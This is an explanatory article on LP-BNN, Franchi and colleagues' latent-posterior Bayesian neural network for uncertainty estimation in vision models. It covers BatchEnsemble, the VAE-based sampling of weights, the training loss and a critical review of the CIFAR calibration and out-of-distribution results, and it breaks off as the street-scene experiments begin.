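# Latent-Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks (LP-BNN): Gianni Franchi's Method for Estimating Uncertainty in Vision Models

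## Uncertainty over weights, ensembles and BatchEnsemble

A latent-posterior Bayesian neural network (LP-BNN) is an image-recognition network that estimates how uncertain its own predictions are. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. An LP-BNN draws some of its weights from a learned probability distribution, makes several predictions with different draws and averages them. Gianni Franchi, Andrei Bursuc, Emanuel Aldea, Séverine Dubuisson and Isabelle Bloch proposed the method in *Encoding the latent posterior of Bayesian Neural Networks for uncertainty quantification* (2020). They built it on BatchEnsemble, an efficient way of running several networks as one, and designed it for large vision models, including those that label every pixel of a street scene.

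The authors posted the preprint on arXiv on 4 December 2020 and revised it in March 2021. In between, they presented a poster at an online meetup on Bayesian deep learning, which NeurIPS Europe (2020) held in place of the usual workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

### Why confidence matters

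An image classifier produces one score per class, and the scores add up to 1. The largest score, which users commonly read as the network's confidence, is often too high. A year before LP-BNN, the same five researchers described another method in *TRADI* (2019), which gives two examples. One is a person in a cat costume, who falls on the border between two classes. The other is a plastic bag, absent from the training images, which a network labels "rock" with high probability. In such cases networks are likely to "fail silently", meaning that their output gives no warning to the system that acts on it.

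Franchi has made the same case in later papers. *Make Me a BNN* (Franchi, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) argues that accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether a network is fit for driving, medical diagnosis or industrial inspection, because users also need to know when to rely on a prediction. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a paper Franchi co-wrote about a software library, explains that a confident mistake could lead to the wrong treatment or an unsafe driving decision, whereas a reliable confidence score lets a system pass doubtful cases to a person.

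In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that modern networks are often better calibrated than the older ones that motivated much of this research, meaning that their confidence is closer to their actual accuracy. But a network that is well calibrated on familiar images can still make confident errors on unfamiliar ones, which a car on a public road will keep encountering.

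### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide a model's uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. In thick fog, for example, a camera may record a grey smear that could be a pedestrian or a post, and further training cannot recover detail that never reached the sensor. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model because the training data were limited. For example, a network trained without pictures of moose has little basis for labelling one, even in a sharp picture, but adding moose to the training data would help.

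Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MUAD*, built a set of 10,413 synthetic street images around this division. Fog, rain and snow supply the aleatoric uncertainty, and nine types of object left out of the training images, including moose, bears, motorcycles and trains, supply the epistemic uncertainty. They offer this pairing as a hypothesis, and it is imperfect. All the training images show normal weather, so fog is new to the network at test time, and training on foggy scenes would remove some of its uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg make the general point that the split is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and its inputs. This matters for LP-BNN because its authors treat results on artificially corrupted images as evidence about aleatoric uncertainty.

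### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights, Θ, that fits the training data D. Many other settings would fit about as well, and they may disagree about images unlike those in D. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) keeps them in play. It starts from a prior P(Θ), a distribution over weights chosen before training, and Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give the posterior P(Θ | D), which is proportional to P(D | Θ) P(Θ). To predict the label y of a new image x, the network averages over every possible setting, each counted according to its posterior probability:

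P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, Θ) P(Θ | D) dΘ

For a real network this integral is intractable. In practice, researchers draw J settings Θ₁, …, Θ_J from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average their predictions:

P(y | x, D) ≈ (1/J) Σⱼ P(y | x, Θⱼ)

Suppose there are four classes and four sampled networks (J = 4). If all four networks give 0.91 to the same class, the average for that class is 0.91. If each gives 0.91 to a different class and 0.03 to the other three, the average is 0.25 for every class. Each network is confident, but their disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty. A foggy image might produce the same average because every network gives 0.25 to every class, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric. The method depends on diverse samples, since averaging four near-copies of one overconfident network gives the same overconfident answer.

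That leaves the problem of finding the posterior. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution Q(Θ), whose shape training can adjust, and searches for the Q closest to the true posterior. The loss to minimise is

L = − Σᵢ E[log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Θ)] + KL(Q(Θ) ‖ P(Θ))

Here i runs over the training images and E is the average over weights drawn from Q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The first part, the likelihood term, favours weights that predict the training labels. On its own it would shrink Q to a single best-fitting point, as in ordinary training. The KL term pulls Q back towards the prior and keeps it spread out. Minimising this loss also minimises the divergence from Q to the true posterior, because the two differ only by log P(D), which does not depend on Q.

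### The mean-field approximation

Q still needs a form that a computer can store. The usual choice is the mean-field approximation, which treats every weight as independent of the others, normally with its own Gaussian distribution. At each training step, the computer draws each weight as w = μ + σε, where ε is fresh random noise, and then adjusts the mean μ and the spread σ. This approximation avoids storing how each pair of weights varies together. The largest segmentation network in the LP-BNN experiments has about 30 million parameters, so storing that information would take about 450 trillion entries.

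The independence assumption can make Q understate how uncertain each weight is. Suppose two weights affect the output only through their sum, which must be near 2 to fit the data. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit, so the posterior is a long, narrow ridge. A mean-field Q wide enough to cover that ridge would also produce samples such as (0, 0) and (2, 2), which fit badly, so training narrows Q's spread in both weights.

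Researchers disagree about how much ignoring correlations between weights matters in deep networks. Franchi and colleagues' evidence in the LP-BNN paper is partly indirect. Techniques that encourage weights to work together, such as dropout, tend to make training more stable and improve results on new data. Franchi and colleagues therefore suggest that ignoring correlations "might partially explain" why BNNs often underfit, that is, fail to learn even the training data well. Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal presented the opposite view at the same 2020 meetup. According to an attendee's notes, *neurips bdl speedrun* (2020), they showed that in a sufficiently deep network a mean-field distribution over weights can still approximate the right distribution over the functions the network computes. If so, modelling correlations is less urgent than the LP-BNN argument implies. However,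 BNNs have been difficult to train, and this result does not settle whether training will find such a distribution.

Mean-field networks also take more memory, because storing a mean and a spread for each weight doubles the number of parameters. (*Make Me a BNN* says the number triples, but its formula also has two numbers per weight.) The training signal is also noisy, because the weights change at random on every pass. In a small test in the LP-BNN paper's supplement, Franchi and colleagues trained a standard BNN on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, at five learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At the three highest rates, the loss went to infinity. The test demonstrates the problem, but the network was LeNet-5, which is tiny by current standards, so the test doesn't measure how severe the problem is in large models.

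### Deep Ensembles

Deep Ensembles train several copies of a network separately from different random starting weights and average their predictions. This method doesn't require choosing a form for Q or tuning a KL term.

Deep Ensembles work well because a large network has many distinct good solutions. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the usual explanation, which is that a variational BNN tends to settle around one solution and capture only the variation near it, whereas networks with different starting points reach different solutions and make different errors. The survey calls Deep Ensembles the de facto gold standard but cautions that their advantage shrinks once the individual members are properly calibrated. Some researchers regard them as a form of Bayesian averaging, with each member representing a different region of the posterior.

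The drawback of an ensemble is that its storage and computation grow in proportion to the number of members. Each member has its own full set of weights, needs its own training run and must process each new image separately, so four members take four times the storage and computation of one. Running them in parallel on more machines saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. This can rule out ensembles for a car, which has to interpret camera images in real time on the hardware it carries.

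### BatchEnsemble

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, kept the averaging and dropped the separate copies. In each layer, all members use one matrix of shared weights, W. Member j adds two short vectors of its own, the fast weights: rⱼ has one number per input to the layer, and sⱼ has one number per output. With m inputs and p outputs, W has m rows and p columns, and the member's weights are

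Wⱼ = W ⊙ (rⱼ sⱼᵀ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry. The product rⱼ sⱼᵀ is a matrix of the same size as W, and each entry is one number from rⱼ times one number from sⱼ. It has rank 1, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. So a member can strengthen or weaken everything that arrives from one input or leaves through one output, but it cannot adjust a single connection independently.

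The computer never has to build Wⱼ. Each output is a sum over the inputs, and the factor from sⱼ is the same for every term in that sum, so it can wait until the end. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Multiply the inputs x, entry by entry, by rⱼ.
2. Apply the shared matrix W.
3. Multiply the outputs, entry by entry, by sⱼ.

The layer then applies its usual activation function. A small example shows that the shortcut gives the right answer. Let W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], r = (1, 2), s = (1, −1) and x = (1, 1), where the rows of W correspond to inputs and the columns to outputs.

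If we first build the member's matrix, r sᵀ = [[1, −1], [2, −2]], and multiply it elementwise by W, we get [[1, −2], [6, −8]]. With both inputs equal to 1, the outputs are the column sums, 1 + 6 = 7 and −2 − 8 = −10.

With the shortcut, scaling x by r gives (1, 2). Applying W gives 1·1 + 2·3 = 7 and 1·2 + 2·4 = 10, and scaling by s gives (7, −10) again.

This section follows Wen and colleagues in using r to scale the inputs and s to scale the outputs. In the LP-BNN paper's equation for this calculation, s scales the inputs and r the outputs, which conflicts with the sizes the paper gives the two vectors. That equation would produce (−2, −4) in the example, and the multiplication would not work in a layer with unequal numbers of inputs and outputs.

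BatchEnsemble adds far fewer weights than a Deep Ensemble. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the members share 262,144 weights, and each adds only 1,024 of its own. Four members therefore add 4,096 weights, or about 1.6%, whereas a Deep Ensemble would need three more complete matrices. For the whole ResNet-32 network, Wen and colleagues put the increase for four members at 10%, compared with 300% for an ordinary ensemble.

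The three-step form also lets members run together. During training, BatchEnsemble splits each batch of images into J slices, one per member. It scales each image by its member's r, applies W to the whole batch in one operation, then scales the results by that member's s. W therefore trains on every image, but each member's fast weights train only on that member's slice. With a batch of 128 and four members, a slice holds 32 images. In the LP-BNN paper's street-scene experiments, memory limits kept the batch to four, so each member trained on only one image at a time. Larger batches solve this problem if the hardware has enough memory for them.

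For a new image, BatchEnsemble puts J copies into the batch, one per ensemble member. The amount of computation therefore still grows with J, and the speedup comes from hardware that can process the copies in parallel.

Sharing so many weights may make the members less diverse, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that BatchEnsemble's members behave almost identically. BatchEnsemble is also not a BNN, because r and s are fixed after training and there is no distribution from which to draw more members. LP-BNN adds a distribution for r, using a small variational autoencoder in each layer, and leaves s as an ordinary trained vector.

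## How LP-BNN samples weights from a latent space

In BatchEnsemble, each member has a fixed vector r of input scales in every layer. LP-BNN makes this vector random. It compresses r into 32 numbers, adds noise to them and expands the result back to full length, rather than taking the more direct approach of learning a mean and a spread for every entry of r. A variational autoencoder (VAE) does the compressing and expanding. It is trained on the members' r vectors instead of the usual images.

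The vector r suits this purpose because it is short. A convolutional layer with 512 input channels, 512 output channels and 3×3 filters has 2,359,296 shared weights. An encoder that mapped all of them to 32 means and 32 variances would need about 151 million weights, roughly five times as many as the largest segmentation network in the LP-BNN experiments. An encoder that maps the 512 numbers in r to the same outputs needs only 32,768. Each member also has its own r, so the VAE gets one training example per member rather than the single example the shared weights would provide.

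### From r to a new set of weights

Each layer of the network has its own VAE, whose encoder and decoder are one layer each. Every time the network processes a batch of images, the following happens for each member j:

1. The encoder takes rⱼ and outputs 32 means, μⱼ, and 32 variances, σⱼ².
2. The computer draws 32 latent variables, zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise.
3. The decoder turns zⱼ into a vector r̂ⱼ of the same length as rⱼ.
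4. The layer uses r̂ⱼ in place of rⱼ, so the member's weights are W ⊙ (r̂ⱼ sⱼᵀ).

The output scales sⱼ have no VAE and stay fixed between training steps. BatchEnsemble's shortcut still works, because r̂ⱼ scales the inputs just as rⱼ did.

Suppose a toy layer has two inputs and two latent variables, with r = (1.0, 0.8). The encoder outputs the means (0.6, −0.2) with a spread of 0.1 for each variable, and the decoder computes r̂₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and r̂₂ = z₁ − z₂. Without noise, the decoder would return r exactly. If the noise is (1, −1), then z = (0.7, −0.3) and r̂ = (1.1, 1.0). With W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and s = (1, −1), the member's weights for this pass are [[1.1, −2.2], [3, −4]]. The next pass samples new noise, so its weights will be slightly different.

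### The training loss

The shared weights, the fast weights and the VAEs all train together. The loss, equation 7 in the preprint, has three parts, which Franchi and colleagues also give on their poster:

Loss = − Σᵢ E[log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, Θ, z)] + KL(Q(z | r) ‖ N(0, I)) + ‖r − r̂‖²

Q(z | r) is the Gaussian that the encoder outputs, N(0, I) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and E is the average over draws of z. Θ now includes the weights of the VAEs. The formula shows one layer and one member, but the loss applies to all layers and members.

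The sum over images is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification. It trains the network to give the correct labels when it uses the sampled r̂. The network never applies the original r to an image, so r affects a prediction only through the encoder.

The KL term pulls each latent variable towards a mean μ of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 1. For one variable it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the encoder can't remove the noise altogether.

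The last term, the reconstruction error, penalises the squared distance between r and its reconstruction r̂. Franchi and colleagues add it to keep the sampled weights compatible with the rest of the network and to prevent the high variance that often disrupts BNN training. The average squared distance equals the squared distance from r to the mean of r̂ plus the sum of the variances of r̂'s entries, so the term directly penalises randomness in the weights.

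Wider spreads lower the KL term but raise the reconstruction error. In the toy layer, raising both spreads from 0.1 to 1 would cut the KL term from about 3.8 to 0.2 and increase the average reconstruction error from 0.07 to 7.

The loss in the March 2021 revision of the preprint also has a factor of 1/L, which the poster's version lacks. If L is the number of layers with a VAE, this factor averages the VAE terms over those layers instead of summing them. The penalty then doesn't grow just because a deep network has more VAEs, but each KL term has less weight relative to the cross-entropy.

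### Prediction on a new image

At test time, LP-BNN samples one r̂ⱼ per layer for each of the four members, runs the image through all four and averages their class probabilities. Unlike BatchEnsemble, it can also take several samples for each member, which produces a larger ensemble without further training.

The encoder is unnecessary after training because the rⱼ no longer change, so neither do the means and variances it computes from them. For four members, a user could store these means and variances, which total 256 numbers per layer, and delete the encoder.

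### How independent latent variables produce correlated weights

The latent variables are independent of one another, but the weights are not, because each latent variable affects many entries of r̂. In the toy decoder, r̂₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and r̂₂ = z₁ − z₂. If z₁ and z₂ have variance 1, then

- the variance of r̂₁ is 2² + 1² = 5
- the variance of r̂₂ is 1² + (−1)² = 2
- the covariance of r̂₁ and r̂₂ is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1.

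A mean-field distribution would force the covariance between weights to be zero. In LP-BNN, the decoder's weights determine this covariance. Franchi and colleagues call it an "implicit covariance" because the network never stores a covariance matrix.

All the weights that leave input i share the factor r̂ᵢ, so they would be correlated even without the VAE. The VAE also correlates weights from different inputs, but only within a layer, because each layer draws its own z.

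With a linear decoder, 32 latent variables can move r̂ in at most 32 independent directions, however long r̂ is, so its covariance matrix has a rank of at most 32. The same limit applies to one member's weights in that layer, because those weights are a linear function of r̂ when W and s are fixed.

The preprint's appendix describes the rank of the weight covariance differently, first as 1 and then as up to J for an ensemble of J members. The first figure seems to come from confusing two matrices. Each rescaling r̂ sᵀ has rank 1, but it is a table of weights, whereas the covariance matrix records how pairs of weights vary together. The second figure describes the spread among the members' average weights, and strictly it should be J − 1, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Neither figure includes the variation from sampling z.

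In practice, the rank may be closer to the figure in the appendix than to 32. A linear decoder needs only three directions to reproduce four different r vectors. Any further direction adds noise that the reconstruction term penalises, so training should tend to shrink that direction unless the noise helps classification. The preprint doesn't measure how many of the 32 directions the trained networks use.

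### Rank-1 BNNs and the parameter count

Earlier in 2020, *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) had introduced a rank-1 BNN that directly learns distributions for the entries of both r and s, and a single value for each shared weight. Its loss contains the cross-entropy, a KL term for r, a KL term for s and an ordinary penalty on large shared weights. The model has no encoder, and its loss has no reconstruction term.

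Rank-1 BNNs also use mixture distributions, whose components, normally four, correspond to ensemble members. BatchEnsemble is the special case in which every component has zero width. On CIFAR-10, Dusenberry and colleagues found that results improved from one component to eight, then worsened at sixteen. They suspect that limited memory caused the decline, since more components left room for fewer new images in each batch.

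One of their tests compared using a distribution over one vector with using distributions over both. Accuracy was about the same on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but using both gave better accuracy, likelihood and calibration on artificially corrupted images. LP-BNN may therefore do worse on such images because it samples only r and leaves s fixed, although this test did not involve a latent space.

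Franchi and colleagues argue that LP-BNN needs fewer parameters than a rank-1 BNN, but the layer sizes suggest the opposite. Here is a count for the 3×3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels, leaving out biases:

| Part of the LP-BNN layer | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---:|
| Shared weights | 512 × 512 × 9 | 2,359,296 |
| Fast weights for four members | 4 × (512 + 512) | 4,096 |
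| Encoder | 512 × 64 | 32,768 |
| Decoder | 32 × 512 | 16,384 |

The VAE has 49,152 parameters, twelve times as many as the fast weights. Together they add about 2.3% to the shared weights, far less than a Deep Ensemble would. A four-component rank-1 BNN would need a mean and a spread for each fast weight, or 8,192 numbers, compared with LP-BNN's 53,248. Because all members share one VAE, LP-BNN would need fewer parameters than a rank-1 BNN, but only with more than 48 members. In layers with 1×1 filters, which have a ninth as many shared weights, the VAE alone would add almost 19%.

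LP-BNN has 32 random variables per member in this layer, compared with 1,024 in a rank-1 BNN, which may make it easier to train. Franchi and colleagues also point to the memory that rank-1 BNNs need in training, but much of the difference comes from how the two methods fill a batch. Dusenberry and colleagues' method copies every training image once per component. LP-BNN follows BatchEnsemble and divides the images among its members, which a rank-1 BNN could in principle do too.

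### The stability test

Franchi and colleagues also report that LP-BNN is more stable to train than other BNNs. They ran it on the same LeNet-5 test in which the standard BNN's loss diverged to infinity at the three highest learning rates. Both networks trained for 80 epochs (passes through the training set) in batches of 128 images.

| Learning rate | Standard BNN: accuracy | Standard BNN: diverged | LP-BNN: accuracy | LP-BNN: diverged |
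|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 0.2 | 22.48% | epoch 3 | 20.02% | epoch 3 |
| 0.1 | 44.60% | epoch 25 | 55.04% | no |
| 0.05 | 49.83% | epoch 65 | 59.68% | no |
| 0.01 | 48.70% | no | 63.73% | no |
| 0.005 | 56.69% | no | 64.41% | no |

LP-BNN finished training at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.05, where the standard BNN failed, and was 8 to 15 percentage points more accurate at the two rates where both finished. Franchi and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the VAE. But LP-BNN also keeps W and s fixed within each pass and adds noise only through z, while a standard BNN adds noise to every weight, and this difference alone could explain the result.

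It would also favour rank-1 BNNs, which Dusenberry and colleagues designed partly to reduce the noise from sampling. Franchi and colleagues say that the reconstruction term makes LP-BNN's training more stable than a rank-1 BNN's, but the table includes neither a rank-1 BNN nor an LP-BNN without that term. The test supports the claim that LP-BNN is easier to train than a standard BNN, at least in a very small network.

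### Other latent representations of weights

The idea of doing Bayesian inference in a compressed version of weight space is older than LP-BNN. Pradier, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Projected BNNs*, a paper from Harvard and IBM, reasoned that finding good weights is easier in the full space, while describing uncertainty is easier in a small one. Their method has three stages:

1. Collect many good settings of the network's weights. The first version of the paper trained separate networks from random starts, and a later version sampled around one trained network to save time.
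2. Train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild those settings.
3. Discard the encoder, and use variational inference to learn distributions over the latent variables and the decoder's weights from the original training data.

In a toy regression problem, the good weights formed two separate clusters. Pradier and colleagues found that their latent distribution covered both, whereas a mean-field BNN covered only one.

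This method compresses all the weights of a network together, so it can represent correlations between layers, which LP-BNN can't. But its decoder has to output every weight in the network. For a network with 30 million weights, a one-layer decoder from 32 latent variables would need 960 million weights of its own. LP-BNN avoids this by compressing only r, one layer at a time. The 2021 revision of the LP-BNN preprint does not cite *Projected BNNs*.

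The two methods also use reconstruction differently. Pradier and colleagues found that rebuilding weights accurately was a poor goal by itself, because two sets of weights can be numerically close and still predict very differently. They therefore also trained the autoencoder on the accuracy of the rebuilt network. LP-BNN similarly applies its cross-entropy term to the rebuilt r̂. But LP-BNN keeps the reconstruction error in its loss throughout training, whereas *Projected BNNs* uses it only to help find a starting point for the decoder and leaves it out of the final loss.

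*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) presents a method without an autoencoder. It writes a layer's whole weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, W = ABᵀ, and learns distributions over A and B. According to the paper's conference slides, the entries of W can be correlated even when the entries of A and B are independent, because many weights depend on the same factors. LP-BNN obtains correlations in the same way, but its random part only rescales a full matrix of shared weights, so the layer doesn't have to be low-rank.

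### How far the latent distribution is a posterior

The "latent posterior" in LP-BNN's name is Q(z | r), a distribution over latent variables z conditional on r, which is a set of trained weights. In VAE theory, r is treated as the data, and Q(z | r) approximates the distribution of latent variables that could have produced it. A BNN's posterior, by contrast, is a distribution over weights conditional on the training data.

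The images still influence Q(z | r), because they help to train both r and the encoder. After training, each member's Q is a Gaussian with 32 means and 32 variances, which the encoder stores indirectly. If W, s and the decoder are fixed, the cross-entropy and KL terms form the standard variational loss, with z in place of the full set of weights. Pradier and colleagues use the same loss when they hold their decoder fixed. Minimising this loss brings Q as close to the true posterior over z given the images as the encoder's possible outputs allow. On this reading, LP-BNN performs variational inference only over z and does not represent uncertainty about W, s or the decoder.

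The reconstruction term does not belong in that loss. With no training images, the correct posterior is the prior, so every latent variance should be 1. With the toy decoder fixed, LP-BNN's KL and reconstruction terms would instead give variances of 1/11 for z₁ and 1/5 for z₂, making the distribution over weights fairly narrow without any evidence. With many images, the cross-entropy sum can outweigh this effect, but the reconstruction term still makes the distribution narrower than Bayes' rule would.

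The factor 1/L also departs from the standard loss. If it divides the KL terms by the number of layers, L, the effect is the same as leaving those terms unscaled and counting every training image L times. This narrows the posterior without adding information. Dusenberry and colleagues avoided fixed scaling of the KL term in their method because such strategies "complicate the Bayesian interpretation".

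The LP-BNN implementation in Torch-Uncertainty, the library that Lafage and colleagues describe, may narrow the distribution much further. According to the documentation, its convolutional layer, *LPBNNConv2d*, multiplies the standard deviation of the latent noise by 0.01 by default. The fully connected layer, *LPBNNLinear*, has the same default.

This reduces the variance by a factor of 10,000. In the toy decoder with unit spreads, the variances of r̂₁ and r̂₂ would fall from 5 and 2 to 0.0005 and 0.0002. The decoder could compensate by learning larger weights, but the reconstruction term discourages that. If it doesn't, repeated draws for one member will be nearly identical, and almost all the ensemble's variety will come from the members' different means μⱼ and output scales sⱼ. The network would then behave much like a BatchEnsemble whose r vectors pass through a 32-number bottleneck,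 and drawing extra members would add little.

Users can set the noise factor to 1 to sample with the full spread. The preprint's lists of experimental settings don't include a noise factor, so it is unclear from them how much randomness the networks in the published experiments had.

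## Calibration and detection of unfamiliar images in the original experiments

Franchi and colleagues tested LP-BNN on two tasks: classifying small photographs and labelling every pixel of a street scene. For each task they measured the network's accuracy, how well its confidence matched that accuracy, and whether its confidence fell on things absent from the training data. The results date from December 2020 and March 2021, so they compare LP-BNN with the methods of that time. Each ensemble had four members, and each figure is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. Franchi and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, so small differences may be chance.

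### The measures

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. The calculation sorts test images into bins by the network's confidence (Franchi and colleagues used 15 bins). In each bin b it takes the difference between the average confidence and the proportion of correct labels, then averages these differences, giving more weight to bins with more images:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

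Here n_b is the number of images in the bin and N is the total.

Suppose a network classifies 100 images. On 80 of them its average confidence is 0.95 and it gets 72 right, an accuracy of 0.90. On the other 20 its average confidence is 0.60 and it gets 14 right, an accuracy of 0.70. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.10, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Without separate bins, overconfidence on the first group would partly cancel underconfidence on the second, and the gap would be only 0.02, the difference between the overall average confidence of 0.88 and the overall accuracy of 0.86.

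An inaccurate classifier can have a low ECE, so ECE is informative only alongside accuracy. For example, with ten equally common classes, a network that gave every class a probability of 0.1 on every image would be right a tenth of the time and have an ECE of zero.

Corrupted accuracy (cA) and corrupted calibration error (cE) are accuracy and calibration error measured on copies of the test images damaged by noise, blur and other defects at several levels of severity. The training images don't include these corruptions.

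For out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the detector flags an input as unfamiliar if its largest class probability falls below a threshold. Three measures describe how well this works:

- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets lower confidence than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.
- FPR95 is the proportion of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when the threshold is strict enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.
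- AUPR is the area under a curve of precision against recall. Precision is the proportion of flagged inputs that really are unfamiliar, and recall is the proportion of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags. Guessing gives an AUPR equal to the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test, so the score depends heavily on how rare they are.

The street-scene tests measure accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels correctly given that label, divided by the number that either were given it or should have been. The mIoU is the average of these scores. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network labels 100 pixels as car, 80 of them correctly, the score for that class is 80/120, or about 67%.

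### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For the classification tests, Franchi and colleagues trained WideResNet-28-10, a popular network for small images, on CIFAR-10 and separately on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, for 250 epochs each. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks' OOD detection on SVHN, a set of colour images of digits. They used cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, for all four methods in the table. The best figure in each row is in bold.

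| Measure | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Deep Ensemble | LP-BNN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy ↑ | 96.33% | 96.48% | **96.74%** | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10 ECE ↓ | 0.0207 | 0.0167 | **0.0093** | 0.0094 |
| CIFAR-10 cA ↑ | 32.98% | **71.67%** | 68.75% | 69.51% |
| CIFAR-10 cE ↓ | 0.6167 | 0.1928 | 0.1414 | **0.1197** |
| SVHN AUC ↑ | 0.9600 | 0.9540 | **0.9803** | 0.9691 |
| SVHN AUPR ↑ | 0.9767 | 0.9731 | **0.9896** | 0.9836 |
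| SVHN FPR95 ↓ | 11.5% | 13.2% | **7.1%** | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy ↑ | 80.19% | 81.27% | **82.29%** | 76.85% |
| CIFAR-100 ECE ↓ | 0.1228 | 0.0912 | **0.0524** | 0.0677 |
| CIFAR-100 cA ↑ | 19.33% | 47.44% | 47.35% | **47.80%** |
| CIFAR-100 cE ↓ | 0.7844 | 0.2909 | **0.1981** | 0.2324 |

These figures appear in both the first version of the preprint and Franchi and colleagues' poster. The March 2021 revision changed some of the CIFAR-100 figures, which is another reason not to put much weight on small differences there. It also added the stability test and a set of diversity scores to the supplement, which had previously contained only the training settings and a list of notation.

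Franchi and colleagues describe LP-BNN as state of the art for ECE, cA and cE on CIFAR-10 and for cA on CIFAR-100 in the text accompanying this table. The table supports two of those four claims. LP-BNN has the lowest cE on CIFAR-10, by a clear margin, and the highest cA on CIFAR-100, by about a third of a percentage point. But on CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble's cA is two points higher than LP-BNN's, and the Deep Ensemble's ECE is 0.0001 lower, which is effectively a tie.

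Franchi and colleagues also report that LP-BNN has the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, both overall and at the stronger levels of corruption. They cite a plot and a table as evidence, but the table only lists the paper's notation. The overall claim still agrees with the cE figure above.

The better calibration came with lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, LP-BNN made about 498 mistakes, over a third more than the single network's roughly 367. On CIFAR-100, it was 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the single network. Franchi and colleagues don't explain the loss. MC dropout is an older method that averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. When it also used cutout, it was more accurate and better calibrated than LP-BNN on CIFAR-100, with 77.92% accuracy and an ECE of 0.0572.

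On SVHN, LP-BNN ranked second to the Deep Ensemble on all three measures. BatchEnsemble did slightly worse than a single network, so its structure alone does not explain LP-BNN's better results.

None of the baselines is a mean-field BNN, even though LP-BNN's main purpose is to improve on that approach. *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2020) reports that ordinary variational inference on the same architecture reached 94.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.029 on CIFAR-10, and 77.8% and 0.097 on CIFAR-100. LP-BNN's accuracy is similar and its ECE is lower on both datasets, by two thirds on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the training recipes differed, but it suggests that LP-BNN was a well-calibrated BNN for its time.

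### The single network's corrupted accuracy

In the LP-BNN table, a single network classifies 33% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the three ensembles classify about 70% correctly. Averaging four networks rarely helps that much. For the same architecture, *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (2023) lists accuracies on corrupted CIFAR-10 images of 76.1% for a single network, 77.5% for BatchEnsemble and 77.9% for an ensemble of four separate networks, a gain of less than two points over the single network. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it lists 51.4% for the single network, compared with 19.33% in the LP-BNN table.

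The diversity scores in the March 2021 revision are also evidence against the 33% figure. They describe how often two members of an ensemble are right or wrong on the same images. For the Deep Ensemble on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, all three published scores fit a pair of equally accurate members that are both right on about 66% of images, both wrong on 24% and split on the other 10%, so each member would be right on about 71%. The same calculation for ordinary CIFAR-10 images gives 96.4%, almost exactly the single network's score in the table. Since each member of a Deep Ensemble is a separately trained single network, the single network should also have scored about 71% on the corrupted images.

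Franchi and colleagues most likely tested the single network differently from the ensembles, or made a mistake when testing it. MC dropout has the same problem, with a cA of about 32% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the single network and the MC dropout network without cutout have exactly the same cA, 19.33%, although their accuracies on clean images differ by almost five points. The single network's cE of 0.6167 is also unreliable, because a network that is confident and mostly wrong will have a large calibration error.

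So the table can't show how much LP-BNN improves on a single network when images are corrupted. The comparison among the three ensembles may still be sound, but *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* reports a corrupted ECE of 0.087 for the ensemble of four networks. That is much better than the LP-BNN paper's figure of 0.1414 for its Deep Ensemble, and also better than its 0.1197 for LP-BNN. LP-BNN's clearest advantage on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on how Franchi and colleagues trained or tested the Deep Ensemble.

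### Street scenes

The segmentation tests used two datasets. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes them as a combined benchmark for finding unfamiliar objects on roads.

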